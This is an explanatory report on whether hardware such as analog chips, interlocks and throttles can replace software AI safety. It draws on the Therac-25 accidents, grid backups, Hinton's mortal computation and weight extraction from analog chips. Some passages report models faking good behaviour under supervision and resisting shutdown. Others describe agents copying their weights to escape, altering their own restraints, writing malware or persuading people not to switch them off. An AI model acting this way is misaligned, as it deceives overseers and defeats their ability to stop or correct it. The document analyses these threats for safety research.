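# Hardware-based AI safety: can the choice of computing hardware replace software safety measures?

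## What would it mean for hardware to replace software safety?

Hardware-based AI safety is the attempt to make AI systems less dangerous through the design of the machines that run them. Most safety work concerns software. Researchers train a model to behave acceptably, and engineers surround it with programs that check its inputs, its outputs and what it can access. Some hardware proposals would change the substrate, the physical medium that carries out a computation, for example by running models on analog instead of digital circuits. Others keep ordinary digital chips and add a physical device that ties a model to one machine, slows it down or cuts its power.

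A device of this kind may supplement software safety measures or replace them, and replacement is much harder to establish. A supplement is useful if it catches some failures that software misses, but a replacement has to keep the system safe without software measures. One can test a claim of replacement by assuming that training has gone wrong and that the filters and permissions have also failed, then asking which accidents the hardware would still prevent.

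### Weights, training and software safeguards

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which perform very long sequences of simple arithmetic, mainly multiplication and addition. A network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, and large models have billions of them. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the gap. It repeats this process many millions of times. The finished weights determine how the model behaves, but an engineer who reads them usually cannot tell what the model will do in a new situation.

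Training-based safety adjusts a model's weights to shape its behaviour or goals. Training might reward the model for refusing to help with a crime, or for admitting that it does not know something. Software safeguards are ordinary code that runs around the model and leaves its weights unchanged. Filters block certain requests or answers, monitors watch for suspicious activity, permissions determine which files and programs the model can use, and isolation keeps it inside a closed-off part of a computer.

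Interest in hardware comes from doubts about both training and filters, which shape what a model says, and permissions, which limit what it can access. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue that training and filters don't remove a model's underlying abilities, and that capable models have repeatedly got round them. They cite experiments in which leading models faked good behaviour under supervision, tried to avoid shutdown or misrepresented their own reasoning. They consider permissions stronger, but an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, needs broad access to be useful and could misuse that access. The agent also runs in the same software environment as the rules that restrain it, so it may be able to change them. Ma and Forzani therefore want to put enforcement in the chip, where the model can't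 reach it.

Those experiments show that training and filters can fail, but not how often, and they are not yet evidence for any particular device. The hardware argument also depends on two conditions. The first is that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the circuit on the chip, which Ma and Forzani state as part of their threat model. The second is that something must decide when the circuit should act. They treat that decision as a separate research problem and sketch two solutions: a classifier built into the chip, which would depend on progress in understanding what goes on inside models, or a cryptographically signed command from a trusted authority. If an ordinary program makes the decision instead, a software failure can leave a working circuit unused.

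### Digital and analog hardware

Digital hardware represents values as discrete symbols. In a typical chip, any voltage within one range counts as a 0 and any voltage within another range counts as a 1. Each circuit restores a slightly weak 1 to full strength, so small disturbances disappear instead of accumulating. A person can therefore copy a program or a set of weights exactly, run it on another machine of the same type and expect the same results. Digital arithmetic still contains rounding errors, for example when a chip stores each weight in only four binary digits. But the rounding follows fixed rules, so an engineer can work out its effects in advance.

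Analog hardware represents values as continuous physical quantities, such as voltage or conductance, which vary from device to device. A voltage of 0.31 volts represents a slightly different number from 0.30 volts. No circuit rounds the value to the nearest permitted level, so any disturbance changes the number.

Engineers accept this inconvenience mainly to save time and energy. A conventional computer keeps weights in memory and does arithmetic elsewhere, so it has to move large amounts of data between the two. Analog in-memory computing avoids much of that traffic by storing weights as conductances in a grid of memory cells and doing the multiplication there. Conductance measures how easily current passes through a component. A component with a conductance of one siemens passes one ampere at one volt.

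A grid with two cells is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a network has two weights, which the chip stores as conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens (millionths of a siemens). The inputs are voltages, 0.2 volts on the first cell and 0.1 volts on the second. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its conductance times its voltage, so physics performs the multiplication. Both cells feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents on a shared wire add up:

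I = (10 µS × 0.2 V) + (20 µS × 0.1 V) = 2 µA + 2 µA = 4 µA

The 4 microamps on the wire are the answer. No processor fetched the weights, multiplied them or kept a running total.

Real chips do the same thing on a larger scale. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at IBM on a chip with grids of 256 by 256 cells, or 65,536 weights per grid. Weights are often negative but conductances cannot be, so each cell stores the positive and negative parts of its weight in separate memory devices. Converters at the edge of the grid turn the resulting currents into digital numbers, and in these experiments digital arithmetic handled all the other steps of the network. "Analog AI hardware" therefore usually means analog circuits for the bulk multiplication and digital circuits for the rest.

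Two kinds of error affect the stored weights. Programming noise arises when the chip writes a weight. If the target is 20 microsiemens and the cell ends up at, say, 21, the answer in the example becomes 4.1 microamps instead of 4. This error recurs every time the chip uses the cell, because the stored value itself is wrong. Read noise changes with each use. The cell's conductance varies slightly, so the same calculation might give 4.05 microamps now and 3.96 a moment later. Amplifiers and other circuits at the edge of the grid add more of these temporary fluctuations.

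An engineer can reduce read noise by repeating a calculation and averaging the results, but averaging does not reduce programming noise. Programming noise also causes two chips that receive identical instructions to hold slightly different networks. These differences matter for what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which learned knowledge works only on the device that learned it and is lost with that device.

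Neither error ruins the arithmetic. On the IBM chip, an image-classification network labelled 84.31 per cent of small test photographs correctly, about four percentage points below its accuracy in ordinary high-precision digital arithmetic. Lammie and colleagues kept the loss that small by adding artificial noise during training, so that the network learned weights that tolerate it.

### Five jobs for a safety measure

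Software safety can be divided into five jobs, and hardware that does one of them may be useless for another.

- Giving a system acceptable goals, so that it does not try to cause harm in the first place. Training-based safety aims at this.
- Revealing bad behaviour, so that people learn that something is wrong. Monitors, logs and tests before release all serve this purpose.
- Resisting manipulation, for instance by a user who words a forbidden request as a piece of fiction, or by an attacker who alters a few pixels of a picture so that a model misreads it.
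- Limiting spread, which includes preventing thieves from copying the weights and preventing a running model from moving to other computers.
- Slowing or stopping a system that is already doing damage, with an off-switch as the simplest case.

The claim that hardware can replace software safety is too vague to assess until someone specifies which job the hardware would take over. An off-switch works whatever the model's goals are, but people still need some other way to know when to press it. A model with good goals may still be tricked, and its weights may be stolen even if it resists every trick. The layers of defence that Ma and Forzani compare also suit different conditions. Training and filters depend on the model complying, permissions depend on people overseeing what it does, and shutting down a whole chip is suitable only when a threat is certain and severe.

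### What happened when software replaced hardware

Engineers outside AI have long faced a similar choice, but they have mostly replaced hardware safety measures with software. Many dangerous machines contain a hardware interlock, a physical device that prevents a dangerous state whatever the software commands. For example, a switch cuts power to a microwave oven when the door opens. Interlocks cost money, and once a machine has a computer, its makers may decide that a few lines of code can replace them.

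The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made that decision for the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine it began selling in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

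The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam and used it in two ways. For tumours near the surface, it aimed a weak beam at the patient, and magnets swept the beam across the area to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with roughly a hundred times the current at a target, which converted the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed a large share of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The great danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam without the target and filter in front of it.

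AECL developed its earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. They were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they could work without it and kept their standard hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control from the start and relied more on software checks instead of duplicating all of those interlocks. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no justification for the figure.

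The accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, show how the software failed. In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. During that time the program was setting the machine's bending magnets, and because of a coding error it checked for corrections only at the start of that task. The part of the program that set the beam therefore missed the change, while another part, running at the same time, detected it and moved the turntable to the electron position. This left the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched.

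The operator turned on the beam. The machine stopped and showed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manual did not explain, and a reading of 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 requested. These stops were common and had always been harmless, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The reading was wrong because the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake with another patient, who died within a month.

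The Therac-20 contained the same coding error. At the University of Chicago, where students learned radiotherapy on one of these machines, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times in a week, and that the trouble then stopped for months. After he heard about Tyler, he experimented and found that certain sequences of edits blew the fuses. New students kept triggering the bug because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. However, the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that monitored the sweeping of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on, so the error that killed patients in Texas was only a nuisance in Chicago.

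This comes close to a natural experiment. The two machines had the same fault and people made the same kind of mistake with both, and Leveson and Turner attribute the difference in outcome to the hardware. The protection from the Therac-20's circuits did not depend on detecting the bug or on anyone knowing that it existed.

A January 1987 accident at Yakima, in Washington State, supports the same conclusion. A different coding error let the beam come on while the turntable was in a third position, meant only for using a lamp and a mirror to line up the patient. A man who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. AECL's quality manager said that the hardware and software changes the company had planned after Tyler, but had not yet installed, would have prevented this accident too.

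But an interlock protects only against the condition it measures. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to fit one. AECL did not, and four of the six accidents followed. A position sensor alone would probably not have saved the patients in Tyler, because the turntable there was in the right place for the treatment shown on the screen, but the beam was wrong. The dose chambers were also physical instruments, and they gave a reassuring reading because nobody had designed them for a beam that strong.

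AECL's final repair plan, of July 1987, included more than twenty software changes as well as new hardware. The new hardware was a software-independent circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, a sensor on the turntable, and an interlock that allowed the X-ray beam only with the target and filter in position. In a safety review that followed, an outside consultant read the most critical parts of the code. The functions that controlled the beam's sweep and energy selection were so complicated that the inspection gave little confidence in them, even though it found no error. AECL added computer-independent interlocks for those two functions. This is perhaps the nearest precedent for AI, where the equivalent of the code is a set of weights that nobody can read.

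Leveson and Turner blame the accidents on a combination of causes, including AECL's failure to follow up early reports and its unrealistic estimates of risk, and they describe safety as a quality of the whole system in which software runs. They advise companies that add computer control to keep the standard hardware interlocks, because there will always be another software bug, but they do not conclude that hardware makes good software unnecessary. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, Leveson warns that software often controls the interlocks that remain in modern machines. Such an interlock may fail together with the software safety measures it appears to back up.

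### Analog and manual backups in power grids

Some security experts have recommended a partial return to analog equipment in power grids to protect against deliberate attacks, a different threat from the honest mistakes involved in the Therac-25 case. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, laid the groundwork in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), a report on America's dependence on digital systems. He proposed that the country give up some of the benefits of these systems in exchange for security. The report's executive summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, recommends simpler systems with fewer functions and the inclusion of people and other elements outside the digital network, which it calls "out-of-band."

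*Danzig* (Walsh, 2015), an interview that followed, is more explicit about the analog part of the idea. In it, he advises regulators to let utilities adopt digital systems for their operations but have them keep at least some of their safety systems analog. His reason has more to do with information than control. An intruder who takes over a digital power station can damage the equipment while sending false readings to the control room. If one gauge is analog and not connected to the network, the intruder cannot control both the system and what the operators see. In Tyler, a false reading had led an operator to repeat an overdose even though there was no attacker.

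Danzig told Walsh that analog devices would not keep intruders out and that he would not generally prescribe them to protect intellectual property or confidential communications. An attacker with enough skill and money could still get around them. Danzig expected analog components to make attacks harder and perhaps more visible, and he recommended combining them with better encryption and separate networks. His proposal thus covers machinery that can physically destroy itself, but it offers little protection against the theft of files, including model weights stored on a digital computer.

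The idea reached American law as a two-year pilot programme. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Senators Angus King and Jim Risch introduced, became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Risch, 2019). It directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to find weak points in the grid and isolate its most important systems, and SecurityWeek lists analog backups among the solutions the Act proposed. *King legislation protecting energy grid from cyberattacks*, from the Office of Senator King, describes partnerships between the laboratories and industry. The programme shows that lawmakers took the idea seriously, but not that an analog backup has stopped an attack.

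Utilities have meanwhile worked on a manual version. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* describes "Supplemental Operating Strategies", the industry's plans for running the electricity grid without its digital systems. The plans rely on keeping physical controls that workers turn by hand, such as pistol-grip handles. They make sense because the grid existed before its computers did, and crews can still operate the underlying equipment. The Therac-20 had the same advantage. A neural network has no older manual version to fall back on, so if its computer stops, the safe state is that the model is off.

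### A test for substitution

These cases suggest that a hardware interlock can take over a job from software only when an instrument can detect the danger by measuring a physical quantity, and the device that measures it and responds works independently of the software.

The Therac-20's protective circuits met both conditions, measurement and independence. The sweep of an electron beam can be physically measured, and the circuits could block the beam without relying on the computer. The Therac-25's dose display failed the measurement condition because the instrument could not register the full range of doses. An interlock controlled by software fails the independence condition, however well built its parts are. For an AI system, the device's trigger, its power supply and any channel through which someone can reset or update it must also be independent of the system.

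Measurability is the harder condition for AI to meet. A computer has many measurable physical quantities, such as its power draw, temperature, clock speed and the traffic on its cables. Some of these bear directly on limiting spread and on slowing or stopping a system. A computer without a network connection cannot send weights over the network, and a chip without power cannot run a model, whatever the model's goals. The other three jobs are harder to express in volts and amperes. The 4 microamps in the two-cell grid would be the same whether the calculation belonged to a bedtime story or to a plan for breaking into a bank. Too much current in the wrong place is itself the harm in a radiotherapy machine, but the harm from a computer usually lies in what its output means and what people or other machines do with it, which an ammeter cannot measure.

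## Why might an AI that cannot be copied be less dangerous?

Analog hardware might protect people without the detector and trigger that an interlock needs. If a system's knowledge works only on the machine that learned it, nobody can run it elsewhere, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. This argument builds on a contrast Geoffrey Hinton has drawn in lectures and interviews since 2023, although he does not use it to recommend analog machines.

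Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, helped develop the methods used to train today's neural networks and worked at Google for about ten years. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he recalls that his last project there was an attempt to run large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on analog hardware so that they would use much less energy. The work convinced him that digital machines are far better at sharing information. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he told another interviewer in 2026 that he had always believed AI would become smarter by working more like a brain, until he saw that digital systems had something "much better than our brains". This realisation, together with a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny, turned his attention to AI safety.

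### Averaging weights and teaching by example

Exact copying requires digital computers, which need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. Hinton's abstract for a May 2023 lecture (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023) describes how a learning machine could instead give up exact copying and use very low-power analog circuits, exploiting their individual quirks rather than correcting them.

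If a model were trained on the chip itself, its weights would adjust to that chip's fixed errors, and the same weights would give worse answers on a chip with different errors. This makes the computation mortal in Hinton's sense, which he models on the human brain. He said in the 2025 interview that a complete list of the connection strengths in someone else's brain would be useless to him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and connect differently.

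Identical digital copies of a network can each learn from different data and then combine what they learned by all applying the average of their weight changes. Suppose a weight is 2.4 in two copies. Training on chemistry papers would raise it to 2.5 in one copy, and training on court records would leave it unchanged in the other, so both copies set it to 2.45. They are then identical again and can repeat the process with new data. Averaging works because the weight has the same role in both copies. The connections in two brains don't match up this way, and if two analog chips have each adapted to their own quirks, an average might not suit either one.

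Because an analog system cannot be copied, it has to teach by example. A younger machine trains until its outputs resemble those of the older one. AI researchers call this method distillation when they use it on digital models. Hinton compares it to education, which he calls "slow and painful".

### How much faster is averaging?

Copies with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits whenever they average their changes, by Hinton's estimate in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A bit is a single binary digit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. In the 2025 interview he estimated that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits. One exchange between copies would then equal ten billion sentences:

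1,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10,000,000,000 sentences

A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would need about 1,600 years to say ten billion sentences. It would take twice as long at ten bits a second, which is Hinton's optimistic figure for human communication.

In the interview, Hinton called digital systems "billions of times" better than people at sharing information, but the figure in his abstract for a lecture that same month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, is "millions of times". Neither figure is a measurement. Both compare the sizes of messages, and a very long message may contain little that is new.

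If one copy reads a 100-bit sentence, its training program may adjust all of its trillion weights, and the full list of adjustments takes about a trillion bits to send. But the program calculates the list from the sentence and from weights that every other copy already has, so the list contains at most 100 bits of new information. The copy could instead send the sentence, which is one ten-billionth the size, and the others could calculate the same adjustments themselves.

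If a thousand digital copies each read a different book, averaging lets all of them benefit from a thousand books in roughly the time it takes to read one. The advantage over a single machine of the same speed is at most about a thousandfold, and it grows with the number of copies, not the number of weights. A thousand analog machines could use the same library, but each would have to read every book itself. The thousandfold ratio fits Hinton's claim in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a November 2023 lecture, that thousands of identical agents can study thousands of datasets, and that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

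A physicist raises further objections in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). The physicist points out that large language models do nearly all their learning before release, whereas Hinton gives the impression that copies in different data centres learn from their users and share the lessons at once. A chatbot that seems to learn from a conversation is only using a stored record of it, and its weights don't change. Two copies may also need to move the same weight in opposite directions. In practice, copies are not perfectly identical, because rounding and the order of parallel calculations can differ between machines.

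The objection about timing matters most for safety because it means that copies pool what they learn mainly during developers' training runs, where people decide what the copies read and when they merge. The other two objections weaken Hinton's case less. Averaging opposite changes does lose some of what each copy learned, but training programs already have to reconcile conflicting changes from different examples. Slight rounding differences do not usually stop a copied model from working.

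### From uncopyable knowledge to safety

If a system's knowledge works only on its own device, the system cannot pool what it learns with copies of itself. Hinton says that people are analog and cannot share knowledge by averaging connection strengths. The idea that this limit would make an AI system safer is an inference from his contrast between people and digital systems. The system's abilities would grow only as fast as one device could learn, so people would have more time to notice a dangerous skill. However, useful lessons would spread just as slowly, because a developer who corrected a fault in one machine could not send the corrected weights to the rest.

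The system also could not escape by copying its weights. A digital model's weights are a file. If an AI agent sent that file to a rented computer with suitable chips, a second copy could run there, and switching off the original would not stop it. A human thief could do the same. An intruder could take at most a list of measurements from a mortal machine, and these would work badly on any other device. To steal a working system, the intruder would have to take the hardware. This step is also an inference, as it does not appear in Hinton's abstracts. It is probably the strongest part of the safety argument, because it holds whatever the system's goals are and even if every filter has failed.

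A digital model can survive the destruction of all its hardware, as Hinton explained in a February 2026 conversation on the StarTalk podcast (transcribed by The Singju Post). Anyone who has saved the weights, on a tape for example, can load them onto new machines that run the same instructions. To get rid of the model for good, people would have to find every backup. Destroying a mortal machine, which cannot be copied, would be final. Hinton describes both cases, but he presents immortality as an advantage of digital systems and does not propose mortality as a safeguard.

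The owners of a mortal AI might hesitate to destroy it because, unlike the owners of a digital model, they could not recover what it had learned if the alarm proved false. Cutting the power would be an easier decision if the memory cells kept their conductances without it, but then the dangerous knowledge would still be there when the power returned.

Hinton also fears what superintelligent systems, meaning systems much smarter than people, would do to gain resources. He expects that they would compete with one another and that the one that seized the most resources would become the smartest, according to an account of Hinton's February 2024 Oxford lecture by Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema Magazine*. A digital system that captured a data centre could use it to run more copies of itself, all pooling what they learned. An uncopyable system could use the data centre only as a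 tool, so it would have less to gain from seizing computers, though it might still seek money, electricity or influence.

Hinton concludes in the November 2023 abstract that people would probably be unable to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. He also counts immortality partly in the machines' favour, because it should make them less susceptible to religion and wars.

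### Why Hinton expects digital systems to learn better

Hinton believes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation. His two reasons are pooled learning and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which he thinks scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He offered this as a judgement in 2023, without an experiment to support it.

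Suppose a neural network should label a photograph as a bird, but its weights are still random and its "bird" output is only 0.01 instead of 1. A programmer could increase one weight slightly, check whether the output improved, and keep the change if it had. With a billion weights that each need many changes, this would take practically forever. Backpropagation uses calculus to work out the right direction for every weight at once. On StarTalk, Hinton compared the error to a piece of elastic that pulls the output from 0.01 towards 1. The algorithm passes this pull backwards through the network, layer by layer, and then adjusts every weight in the direction of the force on its neuron.

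To calculate weight adjustments, backpropagation requires the current weights and an accurate description of how each neuron responds to its inputs. A digital computer has that information exactly, but in an analog device with unknown quirks, the algorithm would calculate adjustments for a slightly different network from the one on the chip. Mortal computation therefore requires a learning method that can use the hardware's properties without an accurate model of them, as Hinton notes in both of his 2023 abstracts.

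Slow sharing would not guarantee that an analog AI stayed weak, because a machine that worked like a brain might learn a great deal from little data. In Hinton's comparison, a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, so it has at least 30,000 connections for every second of experience. A large language model has about a trillion connections, one per cent as many, but receives thousands of times more experience than a person. Backpropagation is very good at packing a huge amount of experience into few connections. The brain has many connections but little experience, so it must learn as much as it can from each experience, which is one reason Hinton suspects that it may not use backpropagation.

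If Hinton is right that digital systems learn better overall, a mortal machine would be safer partly because it would be less capable. Developers could get that benefit on ordinary chips by training a smaller model, but they would have little incentive to choose either option. Hinton said in the 2025 interview that he did not expect AI development to slow down, because companies and countries are competing. The same competition would favour hardware that lets AI systems pool what they learn. Notes in *Frontiers of AI* by justunsix, who attended another of Hinton's 2025 talks, record the conclusion that digital computation is preferable wherever enough energy is available.

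### What "cannot be copied" means

The safety argument also depends on why copying fails, and definitions of mortal computation differ on this. Kleiner (2024) formally defines the term in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, as part of an argument about whether machines can be conscious. He starts from an ordinary processor's instruction set, which is a fixed list of basic operations such as adding two numbers or moving a value into memory. Any processor that implements the list can run a program written with those operations, even if its circuits are different. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it consists entirely of operations from such a list, performed in some order and with some results feeding into others. He calls all other computations mortal.

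This defines mortal computation only by what it is not, and Kleiner acknowledges that nobody yet has a constructive definition. He sees two ways to read *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, the 2022 paper in which Hinton coined the term. On the "epistemic" reading, the device performs a Turing computation, which a digital computer can carry out given enough time and memory, but outsiders do not know all its details. On the "ontic" reading, the device does something beyond the limits of Turing computation.

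The difference matters a lot for safety. If outsiders merely lack the details, someone who measured the device thoroughly enough could write a program that did the same thing, and the protection would weaken as instruments improved. Kleiner's own assumptions also make it hard to count this reading as a form of mortality. He assumes that people can write a program for any Turing computation and that all programs are immortal, so a computation that is only unknown would be immortal too. The ontic reading would provide a barrier in principle, but he presents it as a possible interpretation and does not identify a chip that works this way. How well real analog chips resist copying is an engineering question.

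Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, use the term for something more like a living organism. They agree with Hinton that the software of a mortal computer is inseparable from its hardware, and they accept that its owners could not duplicate programs across machines. In exchange they expect large energy savings, since moving data between a processor and separate memory chips can take nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. Their informal definition has five conditions:

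- The computer has a boundary through which it senses and acts on its surroundings, and an internal model of them.
- It has basic states that it must maintain in order to persist, such as not overheating.
- It regulates itself to stay in those states, much as a body regulates its temperature.
- It draws conclusions, learns and changes its own structure by reducing a quantity called free energy, which roughly measures how badly its model fits what it senses.
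- Its designers develop the hardware and software together, so that the hardware can physically carry out these processes.

The paper's examples include the homeostat, an electromechanical device built by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that switched between internal settings until its variables returned to a target range. Other examples are xenobots, which are tiny biological machines made of frog cells, and cultures of living cells that have learned to play the video game Pong.

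An analog chip with uncopyable weights would not be mortal by this definition unless it also acted to keep itself going, and it is not clear that a drive to survive would make an AI safer. The most advanced class of mortal computer that Ororbia and Friston envisage would also repair and replicate itself. Uncopyable weights would not stop such a machine from multiplying, because each new machine could learn for itself even if nobody could transfer the original's knowledge.

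### What a single machine could still do

A dangerous system may not need copies. Steven Bartlett, who conducted the 2025 interview, told Hinton that he had asked an AI agent to order drinks to the studio during a recording. The agent used an online delivery service, chose the drinks and entered his address and card details, and the drinks arrived about five minutes later. It only had to exchange messages over a network, so its weights never had to move. An analog system with the same access could do the same, or something much more harmful.

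Bartlett had also built software by telling another AI tool what he wanted. A system that can write software can get around part of its mortality because, even if it cannot copy itself, it can write ordinary digital programs, which anyone can copy perfectly. If an analog machine wrote malware, the malware would keep running after the machine was destroyed. With enough computing power, the system might also train a digital model to imitate its answers.

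Persuasion is harder still to block with hardware. In a July 2025 speech in Shanghai, Hinton warned that people could not simply turn AI agents off, because the agents could easily manipulate their users. In TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Delivers Speech at WAIC in Shanghai*, he compares the future relationship to that between adults and three-year-olds. This is a prediction about systems much more capable than today's, but it does not depend on copying. Destroying a mortal machine is final, but someone has to decide to do it, and a persuasive machine could try to talk that person out of it. Human dictators cannot copy their brains either, yet they have done enormous damage by giving orders to other people.

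Engineers could prevent many of these actions by disconnecting the machine from every network. But disconnection also stops a digital model from sending its weights over a network, so analog hardware would then mainly protect against someone physically stealing a disk. Analog hardware helps most when the machine is online, where an uncopyable system can still send messages, spend money and write programs.

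## Can what an analog chip has learned really not be copied?

Whether anyone can copy an analog system depends first on how its weights got onto the chip. Engineers load some analog chips with finished weights from a digital file. Hinton has in mind an analog machine that learns on its own circuits, so no such file ever exists. Only this kind of machine could be mortal in his sense.

### Loaded chips and machines that learn in place

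IBM's chip is of the loaded type. Lammie and colleagues trained their image-classification network on ordinary computers and then transferred it to the chip. Their software converted each weight into a target conductance, typically between 0 and 160 microsiemens, and adjusted the targets to suit the chip. It saved these targets as ordinary high-precision numbers, for use on other hardware, before writing them to the memory cells. If the chip had been destroyed, the team could have loaded the same network onto another one. A thief could have stolen the network by copying the saved numbers, without touching the chip.

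The network also worked without analog hardware. With the weights from the noise-tolerant training, it labelled 87.80 per cent of the test photographs correctly in high-precision software and 86.56 per cent on a simulated digital chip that stored each weight in four bits. The analog chip scored lower, at 84.31 per cent, but most of what the network had learned clearly didn't depend on any particular device. Training with random errors of about 8 per cent in the weights had made it tolerant of differences between chips.

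A company could delete the file after loading the chip, leaving the chip with the only copy. But the protection would come from the deletion, and outsiders would have to trust that nobody had kept a backup. The weights would also have been on digital machines throughout training, and an intruder could have copied them then.

A machine that learns in place, by contrast, compensates for its own defects. Suppose that two cells always receive 0.1 volts each and that the correct output is 3 microamps, which requires a combined conductance of 30 microsiemens. On one chip the first cell is stuck at 5 microsiemens, so learning raises the second to 25. On another chip the first cell is stuck at 12, so if its second cell is set to the 25 learned on the first chip, the total is 37 microsiemens and the output is 3.7 microamps, almost a quarter too high.

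*Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a post about mortal hardware on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point about whole systems. If a system has learned to use its own errors as part of normal operation, a copy of its internal state will behave differently on another device. The writer still expects that people could copy such a system fairly well and then retrain the copy, because a useful replica doesn't have to be exact.

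### Working out the weights from the currents

The conductances in either type of chip are physical quantities, and someone with the right access can measure them. The two-cell grid from the start of the report shows how. Suppose that an engineer aimed for 10 and 20 microsiemens, but programming noise left the second cell at 21. A person who doesn't know either value applies 0.2 volts to the first cell and 0.1 volts to the second, and measures 4.1 microamps on the shared wire. With the voltages swapped, the current is 5.2 microamps. That gives two equations with two unknowns:

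0.2 × g₁ + 0.1 × g₂ = 4.1

0.1 × g₁ + 0.2 × g₂ = 5.2

The only solution is g₁ = 10 and g₂ = 21. The measurements therefore give the values actually stored on the chip, including the programming error, which the engineer's original file would not have shown.

Real measurements also contain read noise, so two readings aren't enough for a reliable answer. The usual remedy is to take many more readings than there are unknowns and find the conductances that fit them best. Lammie and colleagues write the problem as:

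Ĝ = argmin over G of Σ ‖G x_b − ỹ_b‖₂, summed over the tests b = 1 to B

In test b, x_b lists the input voltages and ỹ_b lists the measured currents. G is a table of candidate conductances, so G x_b lists the currents they would produce. The double bars stand for the distance between the predicted and measured currents, and "argmin" means choosing the table that minimizes the total distance. This is closely related to least squares, the standard method for fitting a formula to noisy data. Least squares would square each distance before adding it to the total, which gives tests with large errors more influence.

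The IBM team needed these estimates to design images that would fool the chip. They ran 2,000 multiplications on each grid with random inputs. Each multiplication produced 256 output currents, so they had 512,000 measurements per grid to estimate its 65,536 weights, or nearly eight per weight. They then put the estimated weights into a software stand-in for the network.

This shows that reading weights out of a real analog chip is practical for an experimenter who controls the chip. It doesn't show how well a stolen copy would work by itself, because the team replaced the stand-in's outputs with the chip's own while designing the images. The team's software could also record the inputs and outputs of every layer, while an outsider would have to probe voltages on the circuit or infer the signals from side effects such as power use.

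### How long would it take?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that someone reads a 256 by 256 grid one row at a time by applying a voltage to that row only. Each reading gives the currents from all 256 cells in the row at once. If one reading takes a microsecond, which is an assumption and not a figure from IBM, and the person repeats each reading 100 times, the whole grid takes:

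256 rows × 100 readings × 1 microsecond = 25,600 microseconds, or about 26 milliseconds

A model with a trillion weights would fill about 15.3 million grids, and reading them one after another would take about 4.5 days. Applying random inputs to all the rows at once, as in the IBM experiment, could be faster because every reading carries information about every row. At the same assumed speed, 2,000 multiplications would take 2 milliseconds per grid, or about eight and a half hours for the whole model.

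Connecting the instruments could take far longer than taking the readings. IBM's chip holds about 4.2 million weights, so storing a trillion weights would require roughly 238,000 such chips. If the machine had no built-in way to read the weights and a technician needed ten minutes to connect instruments to each chip, the job would take one person four and a half years of continuous work. A hundred technicians could finish in under three weeks, but a group that large would be hard to miss.

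Averaging repeated readings reduces noise only if the errors are independent. The error then shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so if a single reading of a 20-microsiemens cell is typically wrong by 0.5 microsiemens, the average of 100 readings will typically be wrong by 0.05. But part of the noise in IBM's memory cells changes slowly. The 100 readings take only a ten-thousandth of a second, so a cell that is 0.3 microsiemens too high may stay that way for all of them, and then the average is too high as well.

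Spreading the readings over several hours would average out some of these slow changes. However, the conductances in this kind of memory also drift, so the first and last readings would describe slightly different networks. Lammie and colleagues faced the same problem in their long experiments, and they suggest estimating the weights again as the chip drifts.

None of this noise protects the weights very well, because the network has to work despite it. If the network's answers remain good while a conductance varies by 0.3 microsiemens, a copy with an error of that size should also give good answers. A thief can run the copy on a digital computer to avoid adding the programming noise of a second analog chip.

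### Where measurement fails

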